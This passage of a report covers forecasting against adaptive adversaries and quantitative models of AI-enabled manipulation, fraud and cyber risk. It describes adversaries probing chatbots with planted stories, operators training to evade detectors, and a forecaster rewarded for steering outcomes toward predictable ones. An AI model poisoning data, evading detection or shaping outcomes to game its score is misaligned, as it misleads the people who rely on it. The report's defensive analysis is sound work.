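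Gupta and Ramdas (2022) describe two limits of this remedy in *Faster online calibration without randomization*. Calibration can again fail completely if the opponent also sees the random draw. The guaranteed error also shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of forecasts, and they prove that this rate cannot be beaten in general. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes a hundred times as many forecasts, which is practical for a filter that scores millions of posts a day but not for an analyst who makes one forecast per national election.

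Gupta and Ramdas also found a way to avoid randomising. The forecaster announces a narrow range, such as 49% to 51%, and is judged by whichever end is closer to the outcome. This is enough to restore calibration, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

Calibration, however, is a weak test of knowledge. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One alternates correctly between 100% and 0%, while the other says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first predicts which days will be wet. The *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), is 0 for the first forecaster and 0.25 for the second. This score is the sum of calibration error and *refinement*, which is lower when the forecasts sort wet days from dry ones better. Both forecasters have zero calibration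 error, so their scores differ only because of refinement.

Foster and Vohra's result makes this weakness worse. As *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) points out, a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can use their method to mimic an expert who knows the true probabilities. A company selling forecasts of influence operations could therefore have an excellent calibration record without understanding its adversaries. Customers should also check whether it gave higher probabilities to the attacks that happened than to those that did not.

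### Public forecasts that remain true

Most people who hear a forecast aren't trying to disprove it, but their reactions may still change what happens. A forecast is *self-defeating* if people's reactions make it false, as when a fraud warning makes customers careful, and *self-fulfilling* if their reactions make it true. Self-defeating warnings are hard to score afterwards because a warning that prevented the harm looks like a false alarm.

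Suppose a bank publishes the probability *p* that a wave of voice-cloning fraud will succeed against its customers this month. Without a warning the true probability would be 60%, and every 10 points of announced risk makes customers careful enough to cut it by 5 points. The true probability after the announcement is then

**g(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p**

If the bank announces 60%, the true probability falls to 30% and the forecast is wrong. If it announces 40%, the true probability is 40%, and the forecast is right after everyone has reacted. A fixed point is a value of *p* at which *g(p)* equals *p*.

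A public forecast can be correct even when people react to it, provided the true probability changes continuously with the announced one. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts the same year, showed this with a fixed-point theorem. Many social scientists had thought that such reactions made reliably correct public predictions impossible. For a single probability, the argument can be drawn on a square graph, with the announced probability along the bottom and the true probability, after people react, up the side. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal and the forecast is correct.

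The argument requires people's reactions to change continuously with the forecast. Dawid's opponent violates this condition. The chance of a forgery drops from 100% to zero when the forecast reaches 50%, so no forecast matches the chance it produces. Strictly speaking, no human reaction is continuous, because the number of people who react is always a whole number, but among a million bank customers each step is too small to matter. A single state agency that either launches a campaign or does not can produce a jump as large as the one in Dawid's example.

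The theorem therefore suits forecasts about crowds, such as voters or thousands of small-time fraudsters, better than forecasts about one capable opponent. It also shows only that a correct forecast exists. To find it, the forecaster must know how people will react, and people must believe the announcement. Even for crowds, a correct forecast is not always guaranteed to exist. For a model of markets under uncertainty, *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) shows that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

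Sometimes several different forecasts would each be correct if published. Suppose an election authority publishes the probability that most voters will reject the result as rigged. Announcing 10% would reassure voters and make the true probability 10%, while announcing 95% would spread alarm and make it 95%. Both forecasts would be accurate, so choosing between them means deciding how likely mass rejection should be. An adversary who wants distrust has no reason to disprove the forecast and would do better to get the 95% one published.

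Rewarding the forecaster for accuracy can make this worse. The Brier score, where lower is better, normally encourages honesty, because a forecaster who cannot affect events gets the best expected score by reporting their true belief. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, explains that a forecaster who can affect events also gains by making the outcome more predictable. The alarming forecast therefore has a better expected score (0.0475) than the reassuring one (0.09). In the bank example, the best expected score comes from announcing 42.5%, although the true probability would then be 38.75%. This distortion is trivial, unlike the one in the election example.

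### When a model changes its own training data

A company that runs a fraud filter regularly retrains it on recent cases, and those cases partly reflect how fraudsters reacted to the previous version. Perdomo and colleagues analysed this kind of feedback in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best available model for the data that its own use produces. If D(θ) stands for the data that appear after a company deploys model θ, the stable model θ* satisfies

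**θ\* minimises Risk(θ, D(θ\*)) over all θ**

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data produced after its deployment would give the same model again. A *performatively optimal* model minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)), so it has the lowest risk after people have reacted to it. The two can differ, as in the bank example, where a forecast of 40% is stable but 42.5% is optimal under the Brier score.

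Retraining does not always lead to a stable model. Suppose the bank sets each month's forecast equal to the previous month's true probability, which it can measure across many branches. Starting from 60%, the forecasts would run 30%, 45%, 37.5% and 41%, and settle at 40%. If customers reacted more strongly, so that the true probability was 1 − 1.2*p*, forecasts starting from 50% would run 40%, 52%, 38%, 55% and 34%, swinging more widely each month. Retraining would move the forecasts further from the stable forecast of about 45%.

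The bank could find 45% by simple algebra because it had only one number to solve for, but this may be impractical for a model with thousands of adjustable parts. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding even an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding an equilibrium in a general game, even when reactions are only slightly too strong for retraining to settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that randomising helps here too, because a random mixture of models can be stable even when people's reactions jump and a single stable model may not exist. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that forecasts are also nearly stable if they stay calibrated for many groups of cases on the data they influence.

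A stable model can still be a bad one. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) compares stable points to echo chambers, because the data never contradict the model. Suppose a platform's filter looks for copied text, operators respond by having a language model write a new version of every post, and the platform learns only about the campaigns its filter catches. The next batch of data will contain few campaigns, so the filter will appear to be working well and retraining would leave it unchanged.

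The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same reaction. This is plausible for loan applicants, or for petty fraudsters who copy well-known tricks. But a well-funded operator keeps experimenting, so a filter that stops 90% of its posts in January might stop 50% in June without anyone changing the filter. A model that was stable in January would then no longer be so.

### The dispute over terrorism risk

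These questions became practical after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had to decide which threats to spend money defending against. Its usual formula, threat × vulnerability × consequence, is the basic risk formula with the probability of an attack in place of the number of campaigns. In 2006, DHS completed a computer model that ranked 28 pathogens by bioterrorism risk. It used an *event tree*, a branching diagram of the steps in an attack. Dozens of experts supplied probabilities for steps such as choosing a target and acquiring a pathogen.

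DHS asked the National Research Council to review the model, and the council's 2008 report advised DHS not to base decisions on the model until modellers had corrected its faults. The main objection was that the model treated terrorists' decisions as random events, like earthquakes. The committee argued that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". The report's chapter on *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes alternatives. In one, the defender invests, the attacker observes the investment and picks the most damaging option left, and the defender then limits the damage with what it has already bought.

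*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), written by five members of the committee, illustrates the objection with the 2001 attacks. It argues that experts would have given small probabilities to terrorists choosing the World Trade Center and to their using planes as weapons, and that multiplying these together would have made the risk look insignificant. This is slightly unfair to event trees, because a complete tree also includes every other plot. If a plot involves five choices with a probability of 10% each, that exact plot has a chance of 1 in 100,000, but the total across all plots need not be small. The paper's better point is that terrorists choose a plot because it suits their aims, so the probability of an attack depends on the damage it would do.

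In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, Cox (2008) criticised the formula for, among other flaws, ignoring correlations between its three factors, which can reverse its rankings. Suppose two chatbots each face an average 10% daily chance of attack. Any attack on chatbot X would succeed on half of all days and fail on the rest, while chatbot Y falls for 70% of attacks every day. Multiplying the averages gives a 5% daily chance of a successful attack on X and 7% on Y. But if X's attackers test it first and save all their attacks for its vulnerable days, every attack succeeds and the true figure for X is 10%. The formula would therefore direct money to protecting Y, even though X is at greater risk.

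In a technical review of the council's draft, DHS (2008) rejected much of the criticism. It argued that intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and reasoning when they estimated the probabilities, and noted that one committee member, Stephen Pollock, had accepted that this was possible. A simpler analysis that DHS ran in parallel had confirmed 75% to 80% of the model's rankings. Terrorists choose based on the damage they expect, but DHS objected that the committee's alternatives assumed they always know which option will do the most damage, when the US government could not always work this out with its own models.

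That last objection is strong, and it applies to manipulation too. The French agency LKM published almost 9,000 articles that attracted little visible response, which a perfectly informed adversary would be unlikely to do. A model of the worst possible attacker gives an upper limit on harm, but it may predict actual behaviour poorly.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues made the fullest defence of the DHS approach in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk* (2010). They accepted that terrorists adapt and recommended game theory as an additional tool. But they argued that every probability, whether about a terrorist or a reactor, depends on what the analyst currently knows, and that expected damage is a useful first indicator of risk. Neither side was neutral, since Bennett had managed the model being criticised and Gerald Brown, who co-wrote the main reply, had sat on the committee that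 rejected it.

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes two attackers who have read the defender's ranking of five possible attacks. The first avoids the top two, because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they probably would not work. This attacker chooses the middle one, so the attacks ranked most likely never happen. The second is unsure what would work and picks the attack ranked first, so any ranking comes true, even one from a random number generator. The defender cannot tell from the ranking whether it will be self-defeating or self-fulfilling.

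Brown and Cox also show how past success rates can mislead a defender who lacks information that the attacker has. In their invented data, elite and ordinary attackers use two methods:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 successes in 1,000 (50%) | 10 in 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 in 100 (5%) | 100 in 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers, as the defender sees them | 505 in 1,100 (46%) | 110 in 1,011 (11%) |

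Method A looks four times as dangerous in the defender's totals, but only because elite attackers mostly used it. For either kind of attacker, method B works about twice as often as A. If the defender strengthens protection against A and attackers move to B, their success rates will roughly double. Threat reports on influence operations could mislead in the same way, because a tactic may have a poor record mainly because amateurs use it.

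An attacker can also do research before choosing, which can change the best defence. In another of their examples, a terrorist chooses between attack A, with a 30% chance of success, and attack B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can concentrate on one attack, cutting deaths from it to 100,000, or spread its effort, cutting deaths from either to 200,000. A conventional analysis would recommend defending only against B, because B is more likely to succeed. But the terrorist may be able to find out beforehand whether B would work, and switch to A if it wouldn't. Defending only against B then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, while spreading the effort saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

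Researching a target's weaknesses is much easier for a manipulator than for a bioterrorist. Anyone can ask a public chatbot about a planted story, see whether it repeats the falsehood, then change the story and try again. An adversary may therefore know a system's current weaknesses better than an analyst who relies on last year's audit.

Ezell objected that toy examples do not prove that the alternative methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that a single counterexample can disprove a general claim. Both are right, because the examples show that the formula can recommend the wrong defence but not how often it does. Bioterrorism is too rare for anyone to find that out from experience.

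Brown and Cox also warn that high accuracy can be misleading. They quote an evaluation of a US military system for predicting political crises, which found that simple models could nearly reach the system's 80% accuracy target by relying heavily on what had happened in the previous period. A model that only repeats the previous period's outcome misses the start and end of every conflict.

### Two channels and one budget

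SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* reports that Cox instead preferred that the defender predict the attacker's best response to each possible defence and choose a defence accordingly.

An adversary will run one campaign, through either channel A or channel B. Without protection, the campaign would do 100 units of harm through A or 90 through B. Past behaviour suggests an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of B, so the expected harm is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 90 = 98. The defender can protect one channel completely or divide the budget between them, and each 1% of the budget spent on a channel removes 1% of the harm there.

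If the attack probabilities are fixed, protecting A completely is clearly best, since it cuts the expected loss from 98 to 0.2 × 90 = 18. But an attacker who notices will use B, and the loss will be 90. To leave no weak side, the defender can choose the share *x* for channel A that makes both channels equally attractive:

**100 × (1 − x) = 90 × x, so x = 100/190, or about 53%**

The loss is then about 47 whichever channel the attacker uses.

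| Defence | Loss if the attacker keeps to 80/20 | Loss if the attacker picks the weaker channel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 100 |
| All on A | 18 | 90 |
| 53% on A, 47% on B | 47 | 47 |

Against an attacker who never adapts, the split loses 29 more units than full protection of A. The better choice depends on the share *s* of A's attackers who would move to B if the defender closed A. Full protection of A leads to a loss of 90 × (0.2 + 0.8*s*), which exceeds the split's loss of 47 once *s* is above about 41%. The defender therefore only needs to predict whether *s* is above or below that threshold.

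The adversary's costs can change the answer again. Suppose an attack costs the adversary 50 units, and the adversary gains whatever the defender loses. Under the split, attacking either channel would yield only 47, so an adversary who cares about profit would not attack, and the defender would lose nothing. With all the protection on A, channel B would still yield 90 and be worth attacking.

### Modelling the attacker's decision

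Adversarial risk analysis tries to estimate how an attacker would respond to each defence. Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, developed it from statistical risk analysis and game theory. Standard game theory often assumes that both sides know each other's aims and options, and that each knows the other knows. In a talk the same year, *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, they criticised this as unrealistic. Their method takes the side of one player, who is uncertain about the other. In outline, following the description by Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial risk analysis*, it works like this:

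1. The analyst assigns probabilities to the attacker's possible aims, capabilities, beliefs and ways of reasoning.
2. For each combination, the analyst works out what such an attacker would do against a given defence.
3. Weighting the results by their probabilities gives the chance of each attack under that defence.
4. The defender compares the expected losses and chooses a defence.

In the two-channel example, suppose the analyst thinks there are three kinds of attacker:

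| Kind of attacker | Probability | Loss with all protection on A | Loss with the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the old 80/20 pattern | 30% | 18 | 47 |
| Sees the defence and picks the weaker channel | 50% | 90 | 47 |
| Has the skills or contacts to use only A | 20% | 0 | 47 |
| Expected loss | | 50 | 47 |

With all protection on A, the chance of an attack through B is 56%, rather than the 20% in the historical record. Splitting the protection is slightly better. But if the analyst swapped the first two probabilities, making the habitual attacker 50% likely and the adaptive one 30%, the expected loss from protecting only A would fall to 36, making it the better choice. The analyst still has to guess, but now about the type of attacker rather than the channel they will attack, and investigators may have better evidence about the type.

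The example was also easy because the adaptive attacker could see the defence. An attacker who cannot see it has to guess what the defender will protect. If the attacker expects the defender to protect A, it will attack B. A defender who foresees this will protect B, an attacker who foresees that will attack A, and the reasoning never ends. In practice, analysts stop after a step or two and assign probabilities to how many steps ahead the attacker thinks. They have hardly any evidence for those probabilities, since adversaries seldom leave records of what they thought the defender was thinking.

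Dividing the protection 53 to 47 ends the regress because neither channel is then better for the attacker, so guessing doesn't help. The defender could get the same result by protecting only A on a random 53% of days and only B on the others, as long as the attacker cannot find out which day is which. An attacker who can find out will hit the unprotected channel every time, and the average loss will rise to about 95. Gupta and Ramdas identify the same secrecy condition for randomised forecasts.

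### Options, costs and limits

An adversary can more easily defeat a forecast of what it will choose to do than a forecast of what it is able to do. For example, planted text takes months to reach a chatbot through training data. A forecaster can therefore predict that a story invented in the last week of an election campaign will not reach a chatbot this way before the vote, and reading the prediction does not help the adversary prove it wrong.

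Knowing how much money and effort an attack takes is nearly as useful for forecasting. Alber and colleagues paid $5 to generate 2,000 false medical articles, so a defence that only makes text more expensive to write will probably change little. Getting a false story into an edited newspaper takes a convincing identity, correspondence and an editor's approval. If chatbots relied less on unknown websites and more on edited outlets, a forecaster would expect adversaries to put more effort into placing articles with editors, but would not know which adversary or which newspaper.

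Some limits hold whatever the adversary intends. A radio station cannot directly persuade people who never hear it, and an employee who can authorise payments of at most $10,000 cannot lose $25 million in one transfer. Such limits give upper bounds on harm, which are less satisfying than a single expected figure but more robust to changes in the attacker's plans.

The list of options can still go out of date, especially when AI makes a once expensive tactic cheap. Suppose the two-channel defender has overlooked a channel C, through which an attack would do 80 units of harm. The 53/47 split no longer limits the loss to 47, because the attacker can use C. This is one reason Brown and Cox recommend investing in *resilience*, the ability to withstand or recover from many kinds of attack. Confirming large payments by phone, for instance, works against a forged email, a cloned voice or a fake video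 call.

Suppose the defender could instead spend the same budget on resilience, through a measure that cuts the harm in every channel by 40%. The worst attack would then cause 60 units of harm, which is 13 more than under the split if A and B are the only channels and 20 fewer if C exists. On these numbers, the general measure has the lower expected loss if the defender sees more than about a 39% chance of having missed a channel like C.

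## Quantitative risk models and the rules that require them

The two-channel example ran on invented losses. A model that guides a real decision needs better figures, and researchers have looked for them in survey experiments, in the judgement of specialists and in simulations. The resulting models answer different questions, and each has its own weak point:

| Kind of model | Inputs | Calculation | Output | Weakest input |
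|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of persuasion | Price of reaching a person, effect on opinion | Price divided by effect | Dollars per persuaded voter | How much of the effect survives outside a survey |
| Six-step risk model | Records of past attacks, AI test scores, expert estimates | Multiplication, repeated many times with varied inputs | A range of yearly losses | The link between a test score and real attacks |
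| Simulated campaign | Rules for what simulated people see and how they react | The same population with and without a campaign | Change in simulated beliefs | The rule for changing beliefs |
| Simulated opponents | Archived accounts, a list of behaviours the opponent can change | Opponent and detector train against each other in turn | A detector and its error rates | Whether real operators adapt in the same way |

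### What it costs to persuade one voter

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* estimates that persuading one American voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaign advertising. Both figures come from the same formula:

**cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ share of those reached who change their minds**

Campaign professionals told the researchers that 1,000 views of a YouTube ad cost about $50 during the 2024 election, or 5 cents a view. In the experiment, a video raised support for a policy on college tuition by about 5 percentage points a month later. Because participants had to watch the video and were told to pay attention, the researchers assumed that a real ad would have only 1% of that effect, or 0.05 points. At that rate, gaining one additional supporter would take 2,000 views and cost about $100.

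A chatbot conversation had the same 5-point effect after a month, and here the researchers made no reduction. They then tried three ways of getting people to talk:

| Recruitment | What the money bought | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad on Meta's platforms | 55 conversations for about $200 | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, offering $1 for taking part | 102 conversations for about $264 | $2.64 | $53 |
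| Prolific, a website for paid survey participants | Pay and fees for each participant | $2.39 | $48 |

Running the model accounts for only about 5 cents of each conversation. The rest is the price of someone's attention.

The chatbot's apparent cost advantage depends on cutting the effect of ads by 99% while leaving the effect of chatbots unchanged. The remaining 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 academics and campaign professionals whom the researchers surveyed. The median was 14% and the highest was 60%. The researchers chose the lowest because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. At the median, ads cost about $7 per persuaded voter, and the chatbot costs roughly seven to ten times as much.

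The next table varies the cost of a conversation and the share of the chatbot's effect that survives outside the survey:

| Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter, full effect | Cost per persuaded voter, 14% of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| $0.05 (running the model, with no recruitment) | $1 | $7 |
| $1.00 | $20 | $143 |
| $2.39 | $48 | $341 |
| $3.68 | $74 | $526 |
| $5.00 | $100 | $714 |
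| $10.00 | $200 | $1,429 |

Under the researchers' own assumptions, the chatbot is cheaper than advertising as long as a conversation costs less than $5. If ads keep 14% of their effect and chatbots keep all of theirs, a conversation must cost less than 36 cents for the chatbot to be cheaper. None of the recruitment methods came close to that price. If both keep the same share of their effect, that share cancels out and the comparison depends only on price. A chatbot conversation costs 48 to 74 times as much as an ad view.

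Treating chatbots and ads differently makes sense because someone who types replies is paying attention, while an ad can play with no one watching. But the chatbot's effect probably needs some reduction too. The median participant in the experiments took four turns, whereas the Meta calculation counted a conversation after a single statement. Counting only people who made at least two statements would cut the number of conversations bought with the $1 offer from 102 to 73 and raise the cost per persuaded voter from $53 to about $73. The researchers also concluded from the transcripts that people from Prolific were easier to engage or persuade than people who came through Meta.

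The advertising figure also has a mismatch, because the effect a month later comes from a three-minute video of a teacher talking about his students, while the price comes from ordinary YouTube ads. A second experiment used campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds, but measured opinions only immediately afterwards. Both calculations count someone who now supports a policy as a "persuaded voter", whether or not that person votes differently.

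The researchers put more weight on scale than on cost. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a chatbot that talked to all of them would persuade about 5,500. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid offer on Meta, fewer than one in a hundred made two statements. The researchers estimate that showing the offer to 130 million adults would persuade about 57,000, while a month of YouTube ads would reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000. The rates are similar, at about 440 persuaded voters per million people for the chatbot and 500 for the ads. Ads have a large advantage in scale only if the 1% figure used for them is too low. At 14%, they would persuade 7,000 per million.

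The price of $1 per voter suggested by the first row of the table is far too low for covert slanting. An adversary who corrupts a chatbot that people already use avoids the cost of recruitment, but hidden persuasion is much less effective. In the eight-week stealth experiment by Velez and colleagues, it moved opinion only about a tenth as far as one open conversation.

### From a test score to a yearly loss

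A cost per voter does not say how many adversaries will try, or how much damage they will do. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a procedure for estimating both. They work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack.
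2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step of the attack, and the damage per success.
3. Estimate these numbers for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. This is the baseline.
4. Choose indicators, usually scores on standard AI tests, that bear on each number.
5. Ask experts how each number would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score. The change is the uplift.
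6. Combine the estimates by *Monte Carlo simulation*: a computer draws one plausible value for each number, multiplies them, and repeats this many times to produce a range of yearly losses.

In step 5, the experts look at a test task and assume it is the hardest one an AI system can reliably solve. They then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with that system would be to succeed in writing a certain kind of malware. For each estimate, they give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. After discussing the results as a group, they estimate again.

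Step 6 turns each set of answers into a curve. For quantities such as the number of attacks, the average of the curve is

**average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6**

where the lowest and highest are the ends of the fitted curve. If an expert's curve runs from 20 attacks to 200 and peaks at 50 (invented numbers), the average is 70. It lies well above the best guess because the curve stretches much further upwards than downwards. The simulation also takes all its values in one draw from the same expert, so it does not combine one person's view of the attackers with another person's incompatible view of the damage.

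*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the procedure to nine kinds of cyberattack. Its indicators were Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. The work is slow because even a single scenario, ransomware against small companies, has ten numbers to estimate at five levels of AI ability. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists. Nine agreed to take part, and they estimated uplift for that scenario only.

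For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced the experts. It answered the same kind of questions in the roles of five invented specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, which both the experts and the model estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were often lower, by up to 70%.

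The procedure multiplies these quantities, so differences that look tolerable individually compound. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were each 70% lower than the human estimates, their product would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7% of the human figure. In practice, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human experts gave the higher figures, so the results for the other eight scenarios may be too low, although nobody knows which group is closer to the truth.

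Some of the results look like artifacts of the arithmetic. In the simulation, current AI *reduced* expected losses in two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies. This was partly because the model estimated that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because its ranges tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. Suppose the baseline is the curve from 20 to 200 with a peak at 50 and an average of 70. If the model's best estimate is 55, with a range from 40 to 70, the peak rises but the average falls to 55.

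Human experts also made odd estimates. One apparently ignored the baseline and gave a figure for a world with AI that was a third of it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The researchers also compared each expert's stated uncertainty with how much that expert's estimates differed from the group's. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts widened their ranges when they disagreed with the group and others hardly did.

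The scenario closest to manipulation is phishing by amateurs, who trick people by email. It showed the largest uplift from current AI of the nine scenarios. But Murray and colleagues had no test of social engineering (deceiving people to get at their money or systems) to use as an indicator. A language model therefore estimated the uplift by extrapolating from hacking tasks to how easily office workers are deceived. The estimate may well be right, since AI does write good phishing emails, but the test scores contribute very little to it.

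The researchers call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They left out new defences because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. Although a higher success rate should attract more attackers, the procedure does not link the success rate to the number of attackers. Cox found the same flaw in the terrorism formula. In adversarial risk analysis, the analyst at least tries to derive the attacker's choice, whereas here the expert has to guess it.

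The procedure makes its assumptions easy for a critic to find. In one check, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a baseline model, along with the reasons for them, before sending it to an expert reviewer. The reviewer objected to all three. The check involved only one reviewer and one model, but nobody could run the same check on a report that merely called the risk "significant".

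### Which steps carry over to manipulation

Murray and colleagues think the procedure would also work for harmful manipulation, because manipulation involves an actor, breaks down into steps and does measurable harm, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. Actors and steps for a manipulation model are easy enough to find. Where a cyberattack model might combine a criminal gang, a hospital and ransomware, a manipulation model could combine a hired agency, a national electorate and a network of fake news sites. DISARM's catalogue of techniques could supply the steps.

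Measuring the harm is much harder. The cyber models treat every step of an attack as a success or a failure, which is a simplification even for ransomware. A fake news site may get twelve readers or twelve thousand, so a modeller has to set a threshold for success, and that choice can decide the model's result. The videos that accused James Talarico of assault drew 850,000 views in a day, and Talarico won. The operation succeeded if the threshold is half a million views, but it failed if the threshold is a changed election result, and the total then leaves out the harm to the former pupil whose identity the operation stole.

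The baseline has the same gap. For cyberattacks, the researchers could draw on security companies, government agencies and the police, but they still found that attackers publish little and victims often keep quiet. For influence operations, hardly anyone has measured a success rate, with or without AI.

There is also no good indicator. In experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the number of manipulative cues in a model's replies did not reliably predict how far people changed their minds. A test that counts these cues, the obvious candidate, would also have been excluded from the cyber study, which ruled out tests graded by another AI system. Persuasion experiments with real people measure something much closer to the harm, but they are slow and expensive, and the model they describe may be out of date by the time the results arrive. Murray and colleagues preferred automated tests for this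 reason.

Asking more experts would help only a little. Panels can be much larger than nine (one Delphi study recruited 272 experts), but experts who have never seen a measured outcome have nothing to correct their guesses against, however many of them there are. The simulation in step 6 would work unchanged, because it multiplies its inputs the same way for any subject.

Payment fraud is the best case to model first because success is a completed transfer, the damage is in dollars, and the FBI's yearly totals offer a starting point for the baseline. But Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably understates risk when a few huge cases dominate the losses, because it captures uncertainty about the average and not the full spread of outcomes. They recommend modelling such extremes separately. A company worried about a fraud as large as Arup's would need that separate model more than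 the main one.

### Simulated campaigns

A simulation can fill in missing steps by generating them. In IO Factory, the simulator by Olejnik and colleagues, language models play both the ordinary users of a social media platform and the operators of a covert campaign. Each run had 10,000 ordinary users, and campaign runs added 1,000 operators, or one for every ten people. When a user encounters a post, another language model judges how persuasive it is and which way it points. A fixed rule then changes the user's belief, on a scale from 0 to 10:

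**change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × user's weight × repetition weight × update rate × direction × judge's confidence**

For each of two campaigns, the researchers ran 13 pairs of simulations, with the operators present in only one of each pair. One campaign raised trust in Russia by 0.130 points and support for eating insects by 0.132. The other lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336. All three changes were statistically significant, but this shows only that the simulator produces them consistently. Their size depends on the update rate, which the researchers chose, and doubling that rate would roughly double the changes.

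Olejnik and colleagues compared the campaign runs only with matching runs of the same simulator, and they say the results do not estimate real-world persuasion. A forecaster should therefore leave the 0.336 figure out of any risk formula.

The simulator is more useful for testing how an investigator might go wrong. In the simulation, trust in Russia and support for eating insects rose by almost the same amount, but ordinary users' posts mentioned Russia about three times as often as insects. An analyst who measured the campaign's effect by counting mentions would have wrongly concluded that it changed views on Russia more. Because the correct answer is known in a simulation, analysts can find such mistakes there before making them on real data.

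### Training a detector against an opponent that adapts

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, built and checked their simulation using 20 state-backed operations that Twitter disclosed between 2018 and 2021, with twelve for training and eight for testing. Simulated operators first learned to imitate the real accounts. Most then learned to evade a detector, to attract engagement, or both, by changing the emotion, type and timing of their posts. The detector, in turn, trained against the operators. Finally, the researchers trained a new detector against all the simulated operators, starting with the easiest to catch.

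These tests measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged accounts that belong to an operation with the share of the operation's accounts that are flagged. Guessing would score about 0.5 here, and a perfect detector would score 1.

| Training | F1 on actors absent from the training data |
|---|---|
| Twelve archived campaigns, no adaptation | 0.62 |
| Adaptive opponents of a single kind | 0.64 to 0.67 |
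| All opponents, hardest first | 0.67 |
| All opponents, random order | 0.74 |
| All opponents, easiest first | 0.81 |
| IOHunter, the best earlier detector | 0.79 |

Training against opponents that adapt helps a detector catch operations it has not seen, provided the opponents are varied and come in a sensible order. Training against one kind of opponent helped very little. The detector's lead over IOHunter is too small to mean much, because scores varied by about 0.03 between training runs. IOHunter uses connections between accounts instead of adaptive training, and a platform could presumably combine the two.

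The archived operators were unfamiliar to the detector, but only the simulated ones were trying to evade it. Against the simulated operators, the new detector missed 15%, compared with 43% for the detector trained on archives alone. When the researchers froze the new detector and trained fresh opponents to beat it, it missed 18% to 23%. These opponents could still change only the behaviours on the researchers' list, which did not include buying established accounts or, as the MEK-linked operation did, moving to private messages.

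Operators that learned to seek engagement during the contest became easier to catch because they adopted the rapid, emotional retweeting that had led Twitter to catch the archived campaigns, while those that learned to hide posted more slowly and retweeted less. If real operators face the same trade-off, a risk model should not assume that a campaign can have both the widest reach and the lowest chance of detection. However, the contest used engagement predicted by a model, not the responses of real readers.

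A detector that scores well on a balanced test can also perform much worse in use. On accounts run by Russian military intelligence, the new detector caught 73% while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary accounts. If a hypothetical platform had a million accounts and 1,000 of them belonged to operations, the detector would flag 730 of those and 99,900 ordinary accounts. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts would belong to an operation. The platform would have to set a much stricter threshold, and would then miss more of the operations' accounts.

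### What the EU Code asks companies to estimate

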